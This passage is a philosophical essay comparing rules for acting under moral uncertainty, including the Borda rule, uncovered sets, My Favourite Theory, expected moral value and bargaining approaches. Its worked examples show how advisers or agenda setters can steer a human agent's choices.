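Jason hires C again. He could also have got these scores by adding up the credence in each applicant's favour across his pairwise comparisons. C has 70 against A and 40 against B, for a total of 110. The Borda rule also selects a retrial in Julia's case, with 134 points to 96 for an innocent verdict and 70 for a guilty one. It doesn't have the fault found in Jane's case.

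Because a big win can make up for a narrow loss, the Borda rule sometimes rejects a Condorcet winner. *The Borda count in n-dimensional issue space* (Feld and Grofman 1988) gives an example with five voters. Translated into credences, a theory with 60% credence ranks X above Y above Z, and a theory with 40% ranks Y above Z above X. X beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but Y wins under the Borda rule, with 140 points to X's 120 and Z's 40. Without Z, X would win by 60 to 40. Both theories rank Z below Y, so nobody would choose it, but including it defeats the favourite of the theory with 60% credence.

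A setter can defeat a theory with any credence short of certainty in this way. Suppose the agent has credence p in a theory that ranks X first, and the rest in a theory that ranks X last and Y first. The setter adds k options that are all slightly worse than Y on both theories. X then scores p(k + 1) and Y scores k + 1 − p, so Y wins when

k > (2p − 1)/(1 − p).

One added option is enough against 60% credence. Against 90% the setter needs nine, and against 99% he needs 99.

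In Jason's case, a single change to the list can get any of the three applicants hired.

| List | A | B | C | Jason hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 100 | 90 | 110 | C |
| A withdraws | – | 60 | 40 | B |
| A could also start a month late | 200 | 120 | 180 | A |
| B could also start a month late | 170 | 190 | 150 | B |

The late starts never come close to winning, but they help because each prompt hire gets 100 points for beating its own late version, while the other applicants gain less. Thinking of a pointless delay is also easier than persuading an applicant to withdraw.

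Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, calls the Borda rule implausibly sensitive to dominated options and to minor variants of existing ones. Nehring proposes giving more weight to comparisons with options that are often top choices. For an agent, each comparison would be weighted by the credence in theories that rank the rival option first. No theory ranks a late start first, so comparisons with late starts would have zero weight. If Jason scores each applicant by weighted margins of victory minus weighted margins of defeat, C gets 6 and the other two get −4 each, however many late starts are on the list. But if A withdraws, B still beats C.

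### Two ways to flick a switch

Even adding an exact duplicate of an option can change the result. In a case that MacAskill and colleagues take from Graham Oddie, a runaway train is about to kill five people. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch that diverts the train towards one person, or push a large man in front of it. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks flicking first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She has 30% in a simple Kantianism that ranks doing nothing first and the other two equal second, and 30% in a sophisticated Kantianism that ranks doing nothing first, flicking second and pushing last.

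Because one theory has a tie, MacAskill and colleagues score each option by the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Flicking the switch gets 50, doing nothing 40 and pushing −90, so Sophie flicks the switch. Then she notices that she can flick it to the left or to the right, with the same effect. Each way of flicking still gets 50, but doing nothing now gets 60, so she does nothing.

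Theories with 60% of Sophie's credence rank doing nothing above flicking, and the other 40% rank it below, so every extra way of flicking adds 20 points to doing nothing, while the ways of flicking tie with one another and gain nothing. Doing nothing wins every pairwise comparison by 60 to 40, both before and after the split. It failed to win on the original list only because pushing was also an option.

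MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a size, or measure, with the sizes adding up to 1. An option's score on a theory is the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. If Sophie's three original options each have a size of one third, flicking scores 16⅔ and doing nothing scores 13⅓. When she splits flicking in two, each half has a size of one sixth, so the scores stay the same and she still flicks the switch. Using sizes also makes the rule work with infinitely many options, since infinitely many sizes can have a finite sum.

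But Sophie's choice now depends on the sizes. Flicking wins if and only if pushing the man has more than 2/7 of the total, whatever sizes she gives the other two options. The adviser can change what she does by persuading her that pushing is a smaller part of the space of options than she thought. Tarsney doubts that any natural way of assigning sizes would keep the choice from depending on irrelevant features of the situation.

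Sizes also don't fully solve the problem of inferior copies. Suppose Jason gives each applicant a third, and A's late start takes part of A's share. C scores 6⅔. A used to score 0, but now gains points on every theory because it beats the late start. If the late start takes more than a fifth of A's share, A gets the job. Jason could give pointless delays a size of zero, but he would need to justify that.

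Gustafsson agrees with Marcus Pivato's complaint that MacAskill and colleagues never justify the measure and need it only to make their theory work. The complaint is about a related method for theories that measure how much better one option is than another, but it applies equally to the Borda rule. Gustafsson adds that the measure helps when an agent divides an option she already had, but not when she gains a new one that is equally good on every theory. If somebody installs a second switch beside the first, the two together may well have a larger measure than the first had alone, and the new switch can then affect the choice.

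### Which options should count

To keep changes to the list from affecting the scores, the agent could score each option against all conceivable options instead of only the available ones. Withdrawing A would then leave the scores of B and C unchanged, so the setter would gain nothing by it. MacAskill and colleagues consider this version, which they call Broad, but tentatively prefer the Narrow version, which counts only available options, partly because nobody could work out what share of all conceivable options are worse than hiring C. Gustafsson points out that, without a measure, there would usually be infinitely many options above and below a given option, so its score would be infinity minus infinity. A measure would make the scores defined, but they would depend on the sizes it assigned to a vast number of options that nobody will ever face.

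The Narrow version violates a principle called Contraction Consistency, which requires an agent to make the same choice after losing options she wasn't going to choose. MacAskill and colleagues admit that somebody could reasonably find this troubling, but they argue that neither of the two main reasons for wanting the principle applies here. One is the threat of money pumps, which they think agents can avoid. The other is tactical voting, which isn't possible here because theories can't misreport their rankings. If Jason's virtue theory could misreport its ranking as B above A above C, B would get 120 points and beat C, which the theory really ranks last.

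That answers the worry about dishonest voters but not the one about agenda setters. The person who talks A into withdrawing needs to know only that Jason will use the Borda rule on the remaining options, and doesn't need to misrepresent any of Jason's theories.

Jason could also fix the list at the start and keep using it. Gustafsson discusses a version of the rule that does this by counting every plan available at some privileged first moment. Jason would then still rank C above A above B after A withdrew, and would hire C. This stops a setter who interferes later, but not one who acts before the list is fixed. It also conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, since a second manager with the same credences who had only ever had B and C to choose from would hire B. Gustafsson sees no reason why the first moment should remain privileged. The version that counts only available options avoids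 that objection, but if an agent expects her credences to change, it can commit her to a plan that is worse in expectation on every theory.

### The Borda rule in a space of options

When the options form a continuum, the number of lower-ranked options is not finite, so Feld and Grofman instead measure the area of the region that each voter ranks above a given point. They add these areas across voters and select the point with the smallest total. If each voter ranks options by distance from an ideal point, the region is a circle centred on that ideal point, and its area is proportional to the squared distance between the ideal point and the given point. The point with the smallest sum of squared distances is the mean of the ideal points. For a morally uncertain agent, it is the mean of the theories' ideal points, weighted by credence.

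The weighted mean of the ideal points looks like a good answer to McKelvey's theorem. It always exists and is unique, it lies among the ideal points and so can't be dominated, and the agent reaches it without a sequence of votes that somebody could arrange. It also depends on the exact credences, whereas pairwise majority mostly does not. In the triangle of ideal points, suppose the theories at (0, 0) and (1, 0) have 49% credence each and the one at (0.5, 0.866) has 2%. The weighted mean is then (0.5, 0.017), almost on the line between the two leading theories. But the centre of the yolk stays at (0.5, 0.289) as long as every theory has less than half the credence.

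The result holds only if every point on the plane counts as an option, including points nobody could choose. Feld and Grofman show that excluding some of them pushes the winner away from the excluded region. Their simplest illustration uses a line, where the winner is normally the median. Suppose, with slightly different numbers from theirs, that someone is deciding how heavily a country should tax meat. She has 4/7 of her credence in a theory that favours no tax, 2/7 in one that favours a 10% tax and 1/7 in one that favours 16%. Each theory ranks rates by how close they are to its favourite. For each policy, the table gives the total length of the ranges of rates that the theories rank above it, with the three theories' lengths multiplied by 4, 2 and 1 respectively. The policy with the lower total wins.

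| Rates on the list | No tax | 10% tax |
|---|---|---|
| From a 16% subsidy to a 32% tax | 72 | 92 |
| From no tax to a 32% tax | 72 | 52 |

Having no tax wins if subsidies are on the list, but the 10% tax wins if they are left out. Leaving them out to save time would therefore change the result, even though no theory has a subsidy as its favourite. The theory that favours having no tax ranks small subsidies above a 10% tax, which counts heavily against the tax when subsidies are listed. Under pairwise majority, having no tax would have won with either list, because the theory that favours it has more than half of the credence.

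Feld and Grofman also advise a setter who wants X to finish ahead of Y to add options that X beats by much more than Y does. The added options can lose to both X and Y, or beat both, because only the difference between the margins matters. They conclude that the Borda rule is "very easy to manipulate" and recommend it only when it is clear what the options are. A fixed shortlist might meet that condition, but Ruth's possible budgets hardly do, because she has to decide whether to count budgets with money left unspent and whether to treat amounts that differ by a pound as separate options.

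### Whether places in a ranking measure anything

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, objects that the Borda rule doesn't treat ordinal theories as purely ordinal. It treats the step from first place to second as equal to the step from second to third, which is arbitrary unless the theory has hidden values underlying its ranking. For example, when a theory ranks A's late start between A and B, the rule gives the month's delay as much weight as the difference between the late start and B.

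MacAskill and colleagues support the Borda rule with a theorem by Peyton Young. Among rules that score options by their places in each ranking, it is the only one that satisfies a condition called Cancellation. Cancellation requires an agent to treat all the options as equally appropriate if, for every pair, she thinks each option is equally likely to be the better one. Suppose she has 50% credence in a theory that ranks A above B above C and 50% in one that ranks C above B above A. Cancellation then requires her to treat all three as equally appropriate, but someone might prefer B because it is sure not to be the worst. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this preference is like risk aversion, and that an agent who shouldn't be risk-averse about expected moral value shouldn't be risk-averse here either. But the comparison is hard to draw for ordinal theories, because whether A is a fair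 gamble compared with B depends on whether B is nearer to the top or to the bottom, and an ordinal theory does not specify that.

### Keeping only the uncovered options

Tarsney's alternative uses only the direction of each majority and accepts the whole uncovered set, which leaves out an option only if some rival beats both it and everything it beats. Duggan (2011), in *Uncovered Sets*, compares several definitions of covering, which all agree when no two options tie. Tarsney uses McKelvey's, under which X covers Y if X beats Y, everything that beats X also beats Y, and everything that beats or ties with X also beats or ties with Y.

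In a cycle of three, the uncovered set contains all three options. A beats B, but B beats C and A doesn't, so A doesn't cover B. The same is true of the other two pairs. Under this rule, Jason may hire any of the three, which accurately reflects what his majorities support but doesn't determine whom he should hire.

The rule does better at excluding bad options. A dominated option is always covered, because an option that every theory ranks higher beats it and everything it beats. The rule therefore excludes late starts, and adding them doesn't affect whether A, B or C is covered. A Condorcet winner covers every other option, so Sophie does nothing whether she has one way to flick the switch or two.

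The rule also gives a reasonable result in Tactical Decisions, which is only one case but is the one that counted against Simpson–Kramer. Before Jane hears the new arguments, B covers C, and the uncovered options are A, B and D. Afterwards, A covers B, and the uncovered options are A, C and D. The change removes B and adds C, which the newly strengthened theory ranks first.

On a plane, the uncovered set limits how far the agent can move. As with looking ahead, the limit depends on the yolk, and every uncovered budget lies within 4r of the yolk's centre. Feld and Grofman cite a similar result by John Ferejohn, McKelvey and Edward Packel, which shows that most reasonable agenda processes lead to outcomes within four radii of the centre. The limit is loose with three theories. In the triangle, it is twice the distance from the centre to each ideal point.

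The uncovered set often has several members, so the agent still needs a way to choose among them, and the order can matter again. Suppose she removes the covered options and then compares the rest two at a time. In Miller's example with four options, this removes D, the dominated option, so no order can lead her to it. But A, B and C remain and form a cycle in which the last to enter wins, so the setter can still get any of the three. If the options reach her in pairs from the start, the uncovered set of each pair is its winner, and the value pump works as before.

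Jason could draw lots among the uncovered applicants, which would make the order irrelevant. The setter could then try to change who is on the list. If one applicant withdraws, one of the remaining two beats the other and becomes the only uncovered option. The setter has to persuade B to withdraw to get C hired, C to get A hired, and A to get B hired.

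## Rules that do without majority comparisons

The simplest way to avoid a cycle among theories is to follow only the one with the most credence, as My Favourite Theory prescribes. Under this rule, Jason follows his consequentialist view, in which he has 40% credence, and hires C. The order of comparisons makes no difference because the same ranking settles them all. An agenda setter can't lead him to a dominated option, since his favourite theory ranks something else higher. If the favourite theory's own ranking contains a cycle, Gustafsson attributes the problem to the theory rather than the rule.

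Gustafsson and Torpman defended the rule in 2014, arguing that it resists value pumps and needs no intertheoretic comparisons. The rule also resembles what many people do when they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly.

Critics often complain that the rule ignores how much is at stake. Suppose an agent has 51% credence in a theory that scores two options at 5 and 4, and 49% in a theory that scores them at 1 and 4. Under the rule, the agent chooses the first option, although the gap between the options is three times as large on the second theory. Defenders reply that the two gaps are in different units, so calling one larger assumes a comparison that nobody has justified.

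### Splitting a theory into versions

The more awkward objection is about how to count theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. She divides her credence in utilitarianism equally among ten versions, so each has 9%, and egoism becomes her favourite theory. She may then have to do something she is 90% sure is wrong.

An adviser could use this on Jason. Suppose the adviser can get Jason to divide any of his theories into two equally plausible versions that rank the three applicants in the same order.

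| Theories the adviser splits | Favourite theory | Jason hires |
|---|---|---|
| None | consequentialism, 40% | C |
| Consequentialism and non-consequentialism | virtue theory, 30% | A |
| Consequentialism and virtue theory | non-consequentialism, 30% | B |

Gustafsson and Torpman propose a principle for counting theories. The agent should treat two theories as versions of the same theory if and only if she is certain that she will never face a choice on which they disagree. This rules out merely verbal splits. But Jason can hardly be certain that two versions of consequentialism that weigh future people differently will never disagree about a choice he faces, so the adviser can still split the theory just by pointing out a real distinction that Jason had overlooked.

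MacAskill objects that the principle also gives bad results when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Suppose someone is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, but doesn't know how much more. Her credence is split among many versions of the view, and she has less credence in each of them than in utilitarianism. The principle then requires her to follow utilitarianism, even when doing so is wrong according to every version of prioritarianism.

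Gustafsson answers with a dilemma. If the complaint is that the agent should do what is most likely to be right, it relies on My Favourite Option, which is vulnerable to value pumps. If the complaint is that the versions belong together, some principle groups them, and My Favourite Theory can adopt that principle. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks theories can't be grouped at all, but it doesn't supply the principle. Gustafsson adds that a theory with an arbitrary element perhaps deserves its disadvantage. But an agent who counts arbitrariness against a theory should already have lowered her credence in it, so the rule would penalise the theory twice.

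### Putting every theory on one scale

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which Gustafsson calls expected moral value, takes all the theories into account and still produces a single ranking. Each option gets one number, and if the theories score it the same way whatever else is available, that number doesn't depend on the other options or the order in which they are considered. A dominated option can't win because some other option scores higher on every theory.

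Comparing options by expected score requires a fixed exchange rate between the theories' units. Suppose each of Jason's theories gives its first choice 2, its second 1 and its last 0. If a unit counts the same on every theory, C's expected score is 1.1, A's is 1.0 and B's is 0.9. If a unit on the virtue theory counts double, A wins with 1.6. If a unit on the non-consequentialist theory counts double, B wins with 1.5. Whoever sets the exchange rates can therefore get any of the three hired, but the same rates then apply to all of Jason's other choices.

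How an agent compares the stakes between theories can determine which theory she follows in almost every choice. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of average utilitarianism, which values average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism, which values the sum. If an agent assumes that the two theories agree about how much is at stake in a world with one person, she will follow total utilitarianism in almost every real choice, even if she thinks average utilitarianism is much more likely. If she assumes instead that they agree about worlds with 10^100 people, she will almost always follow average utilitarianism.

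*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* proposes that the agent supply the scale herself, by asking how much she would desire each option if a given theory were true. The exchange rates then stay fixed as long as her desires do. Others hope for a universal scale on which every theory measures moral value. Gustafsson argues that this would only move the arbitrariness to the agent's credences. Two versions of utilitarianism could differ on such a scale only in that the second makes every difference in value twice as large. The usual arguments for utilitarianism don't favour either version, so the agent has no good reason to divide her credence between them in any particular way, yet the division affects her expected values.

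### Resetting the scale for each choice

The agent can set the exchange rates by a statistical rule instead of looking for the true ones. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. Another rule, variance normalization, rescales each theory's scores so that their variance, a measure of spread, is the same for every theory.

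Cycles return under both rules if the agent resets the scale for every choice. With only two options, a theory's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0, however large the gap between them was before. The table compares the expected gains in Jason's case.

| Comparison | On a fixed scale | After resetting |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A, 0.7 to 0.6 | A, 0.7 to 0.3 |
| C against A | C, 0.7 to 0.6 | C, 0.7 to 0.3 |
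| B against C | C, 0.8 to 0.6 | B, 0.6 to 0.4 |

Only the last result changes. On the fixed scale, C beats B by 2 on the consequentialist theory, which has 40% credence, and B beats C by 1 on each of the other theories, which together have 60%. Resetting shrinks the gap of 2 to 1, so B wins. The right-hand column matches pairwise majority. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use a case with this structure to prove that every statistical rule of this kind produces cycles if the agent applies it separately to each choice.

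They therefore prefer to set the scale once, over all the options the agent might ever face, weighted by how likely she originally thought them. They use her original credences because updating them would change the exchange rates as she learned more. A fixed scale also allows a lie to be minor on a utilitarian theory and grave on a Kantian one, which is impossible if every choice has the same stakes on every theory. As with the Broad version of the Borda rule, an agent will often have little idea where an option falls among all possible options. They accept this because they want to say what makes a choice correct, not to offer a method that is easy to use.

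The choice of statistic used to normalize theories matters too. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose best outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If both theories are normalized to have the same range, a lie is as bad on the second theory as going from the best outcome to the worst is on the first. She must then tell a murderer the truth about where her family is hiding. Variance normalization gives the theory that forbids lying less influence than range normalization does.

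### Letting the theories bargain

Newberry and Ord try to include every theory without using a common scale. In their moral parliament, an idea Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006, delegates can propose new options, compromise, or trade votes across motions before voting. The delegates expect proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, but the option with the most votes actually wins.

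The delegates falsely believe that a lottery weighted by votes will decide the outcome, which gives small parties something to bargain with. If delegates expected a plurality vote, 51 of them for one theory could ignore the other 49. In a lottery, those 49 votes would give a 49% chance of an outcome the larger party may hate, so it has a reason to make concessions. The option with the most votes actually wins, so the agent doesn't act on an unpopular option merely because it won a draw.

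In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing her dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours pork pie because she likes it best. She has 30% credence in a view on which pigs matter but clams don't, which favours linguine with clams, and 10% in a view on which all animals matter, which favours lentil curry. The remaining 20% is in a view that forbids only the pork. My Favourite Theory selects the pie, and My Favourite Option selects the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry because no delegate strongly objects to it, though the example is not detailed enough to work out the bargaining.

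If Jason puts all three applicants into one motion, there is no order to set. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, no deal benefits everyone who would have to make it, so the delegates vote for their favourites and C wins with 40 of the 100 votes. If he holds a separate vote on each pair, no compromise is possible between two applicants, so the larger side wins. The result of the elimination procedure then depends on the order, as before.

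Newberry and Ord concede that separate votes can also produce a series of decisions that every theory ranks below some other series. The problem shrinks as the parliament decides more questions together, and disappears if it settles the agent's whole life in one motion, but nobody could work out what such a motion should contain. They think inconsistency across choices is almost unavoidable for any method that stops a theory with a tiny credence and huge stakes from dominating the decisions. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to uncertainty about facts is reckless in this way, too timid, or intransitive.

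### Bargaining by formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the debate with a formula that John Nash devised for bargaining between people. The agent first identifies a disagreement point, which represents what happens if the theories can't agree. She then chooses the option, or the lottery over options, that maximizes

(gain on T1)^(credence in T1) × (gain on T2)^(credence in T2) × …

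where each gain is the improvement over the disagreement point. Multiplying one theory's scores by ten multiplies every product by the same factor, so the choice needs no intertheoretic comparison. Dividing a theory into identical copies makes no difference either, because x^0.2 × x^0.2 = x^0.4. This removes the simplest form of the objection to My Favourite Theory.

But somebody has to choose the disagreement point, and since the bargaining is only a metaphor, there may be no fact about what would happen without a deal. One of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's suggestions is to set the point at the score each theory gives its worst available option. An adviser could then move the disagreement point by adding bad options to the list, unless the agent excludes dominated options when calculating it.

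*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) derives the disagreement point from ownership. Each theory owns a share of the agent's resources equal to her credence in it, and she spends that share as the theory recommends unless a deal would benefit the theories involved. If Ruth divides her credence equally among her three single-minded theories, each cause gets £30,000. With credences of 49%, 49% and 2%, the shares are £44,100, £44,100 and £1,800. Ownership rules out the changes that led her to leave £87,000 unspent, because each took money from a cause whose theory opposed the change.

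Bargaining between theories matters when the actions they favour would cancel each other out. Suppose a donor has half her credence in total utilitarianism, which favours funding fertility treatment, and half in anti-natalism, which favours funding contraception. Splitting her money equally between the two would achieve nothing on either theory. Bed nets against malaria are a modest good on both theories, so the bargain is to spend everything on those.

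When a choice can't be divided, as in Jason's case, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket instead of a share of the money, and let the theories make deals before the draw. If the theories can't agree on a single option, one version of the proposal selects the option most likely to win. When there are only two options and the theories disagree, they have nothing to trade. This version then gives the same result as pairwise majority, so Jason's cycle returns if he considers the applicants in pairs.

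Grouping choices differently can change the result even when no cycle is possible. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt in which Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The case has no scores, but the following ones fit its description.

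| Combination | Utilitarianism | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, help the homeless | 1 | 1 |
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 11 | 0 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | 0 | 11 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 10 | 10 |

If Jenny makes both choices together, she follows each theory on the choice that matters more under that theory, so she lets two die and reduces extinction risk. If she makes them separately, she can't trade one against the other, so each choice is a tie and all four combinations are permissible. One of these, killing one and helping the homeless, is much worse on both theories than letting two die and reducing extinction risk.

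Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options are all the plans she is able to decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both matters at once, so she should treat them as one choice. That seems right when she knows about both. An adviser could still separate the choices by not mentioning the donation until she had made the first one.

### A loss without a cycle

Gustafsson shows that a similar loss can arise when an agent's credences change, and that it affects every rule in the literature that avoids intertheoretic comparisons. Suppose Ruth has a credence of 1/2 in each of two moral theories. One counts only the good she does for the poor, and the other counts only the good she does for animals. She is about to read a paper that contains a strong argument for one of the theories, and she thinks it is equally likely to be either. Reading the paper will raise her credence in that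 theory by e. She will then choose between a project that specialises in the cause the paper supports and a joint project that helps both.

| What the paper supports | Project | Good for the poor | Good for animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty theory | Specialised | 5 | 1 |
| Poverty theory | Joint | 4 | 4 |
| Animal theory | Specialised | 1 | 5 |
| Animal theory | Joint | 4 | 4 |

If e is 0.1, then whichever theory the paper supports, Ruth will have 60% credence in it, and My Favourite Theory will require her to choose the specialised project.

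Before she reads the paper, we can work out what this plan is worth if the poverty theory is true. The chance that the paper supports the poverty theory and that theory is true is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. The chance that the theory is true is 0.5. If it is true, the paper therefore supports it with probability 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The expected value of always choosing the specialised project is then

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

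For any shift e, the same calculation gives 3 + 4e. Always choosing the joint project gives 4, which is higher as long as e is less than 1/4. The figures are the same if the animal theory is true. Ruth is therefore certain in advance that following My Favourite Theory has a lower expected value than another plan she could follow. She knows this without comparing the two theories, because the calculation compares 3.4 with 4 on the same theory each time.

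Unlike the loss in the value pump, this loss is only in expectation. If the poverty theory is true and the paper supports it, Ruth does 5 units of good for the poor instead of 4. But the shortfall, 1 − 4e, is largest when the paper's argument is weak. A tiny shift is enough to make her abandon one theory for the other, even though the paper is then very weak evidence of which is true.

Ruth's problem arises because she always follows whichever theory she currently finds more likely, even when the choice matters little according to that theory and a great deal according to the other. It doesn't involve a majority cycle, since she has only two theories, never chooses among more than two options, and has consistent preferences after reading the paper.

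Other rules give the same result because, with two options and no common scale, all they can use is which option each theory prefers and how much credence it has:

- My Favourite Option chooses the specialised project because it has a 60% chance of being right.
- The Borda rule, scored as in Sophie's case, gives it 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points and the joint project −0.2.
- If Ruth resets the scale for each choice, the specialised project gets 0.6 and the joint project 0.4. Variance normalization agrees, because with two options it is equivalent to equalising the best and worst scores.

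Pairwise majority and the uncovered set also select the specialised project, since it wins the only comparison there is.

The projects on offer depend on what the paper says, which may seem odd, but an adviser could easily arrange this by waiting to see which theory Ruth comes to favour and then offering the matching project. Gustafsson also gives a version in which what the paper says has no effect on the options. After Ruth reads the paper, a fair coin toss determines which cause the specialised project helps. That project now does 7 units of good for its own cause and 1 for the other, while the joint project does 6 for each. Ruth chooses the specialised project only when it helps the cause she has come to favour. On each theory, her plan has an expected value of 5 + 3e, or 5.3 when e is 0.1, compared with 6 for always choosing the joint project.

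### What Ruth would have to give up

Ruth could avoid the loss by choosing a plan before she reads the paper. If her theories bargained at that point, they would agree on the joint project in both cases. Without a deal, each theory would have an even chance of imposing its own favourite plan, which is to specialise only if the paper supports it. Each theory's expected value would then be 3.7, less than the 4 it would get from the joint project. The Borda rule also recommends the joint project if it ranks whole plans from the start.

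But once the paper turns out to support the poverty theory, Ruth would have to choose the joint project because of what she would have done if it had supported the animal theory. This violates Decision-Tree Separability, since she can no longer reach the choice she would have faced in that case. Gustafsson adds that keeping to the plan means ignoring new moral evidence.

Gustafsson argues that a rule without intertheoretic comparisons can't avoid the losing plan in any other way. When two theories disagree about two options and nothing can be said about the stakes, it is hard to see what a conscientious person could do except follow the more credible theory. If only reachable options matter, she must do this whatever the paper says, and her choices then add up to the losing plan. A rule that permitted either project each time would also permit the losing plan.

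Maximizing expected moral value avoids the problem without giving up Decision-Tree Separability, even if the exchange rate between theories is arbitrary. Suppose one unit on the animal theory is worth k units on the poverty theory. When Ruth has 60% credence in the poverty theory, the specialised project has an expected gain of 0.6 × 1 on that theory and an expected loss of 0.4 × 3k on the other, so she chooses it only if k is less than 1/2. When she has 60% credence in the animal theory, by the same reasoning, she chooses the specialised project only if k is more than 2. No value of k meets both conditions, so no fixed exchange rate can lead her to specialise in both cases.

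If an adviser persuades her to change the rate with the news, using 0.4 when the paper supports the poverty theory and 2.5 when it supports the animal theory, she will choose the specialised project either way. Gustafsson's guarantee therefore depends on using the same comparisons throughout. Given that condition, Gustafsson concludes that maximizing expected moral value might still be the best approach to moral uncertainty, although its recommendations are partly arbitrary.
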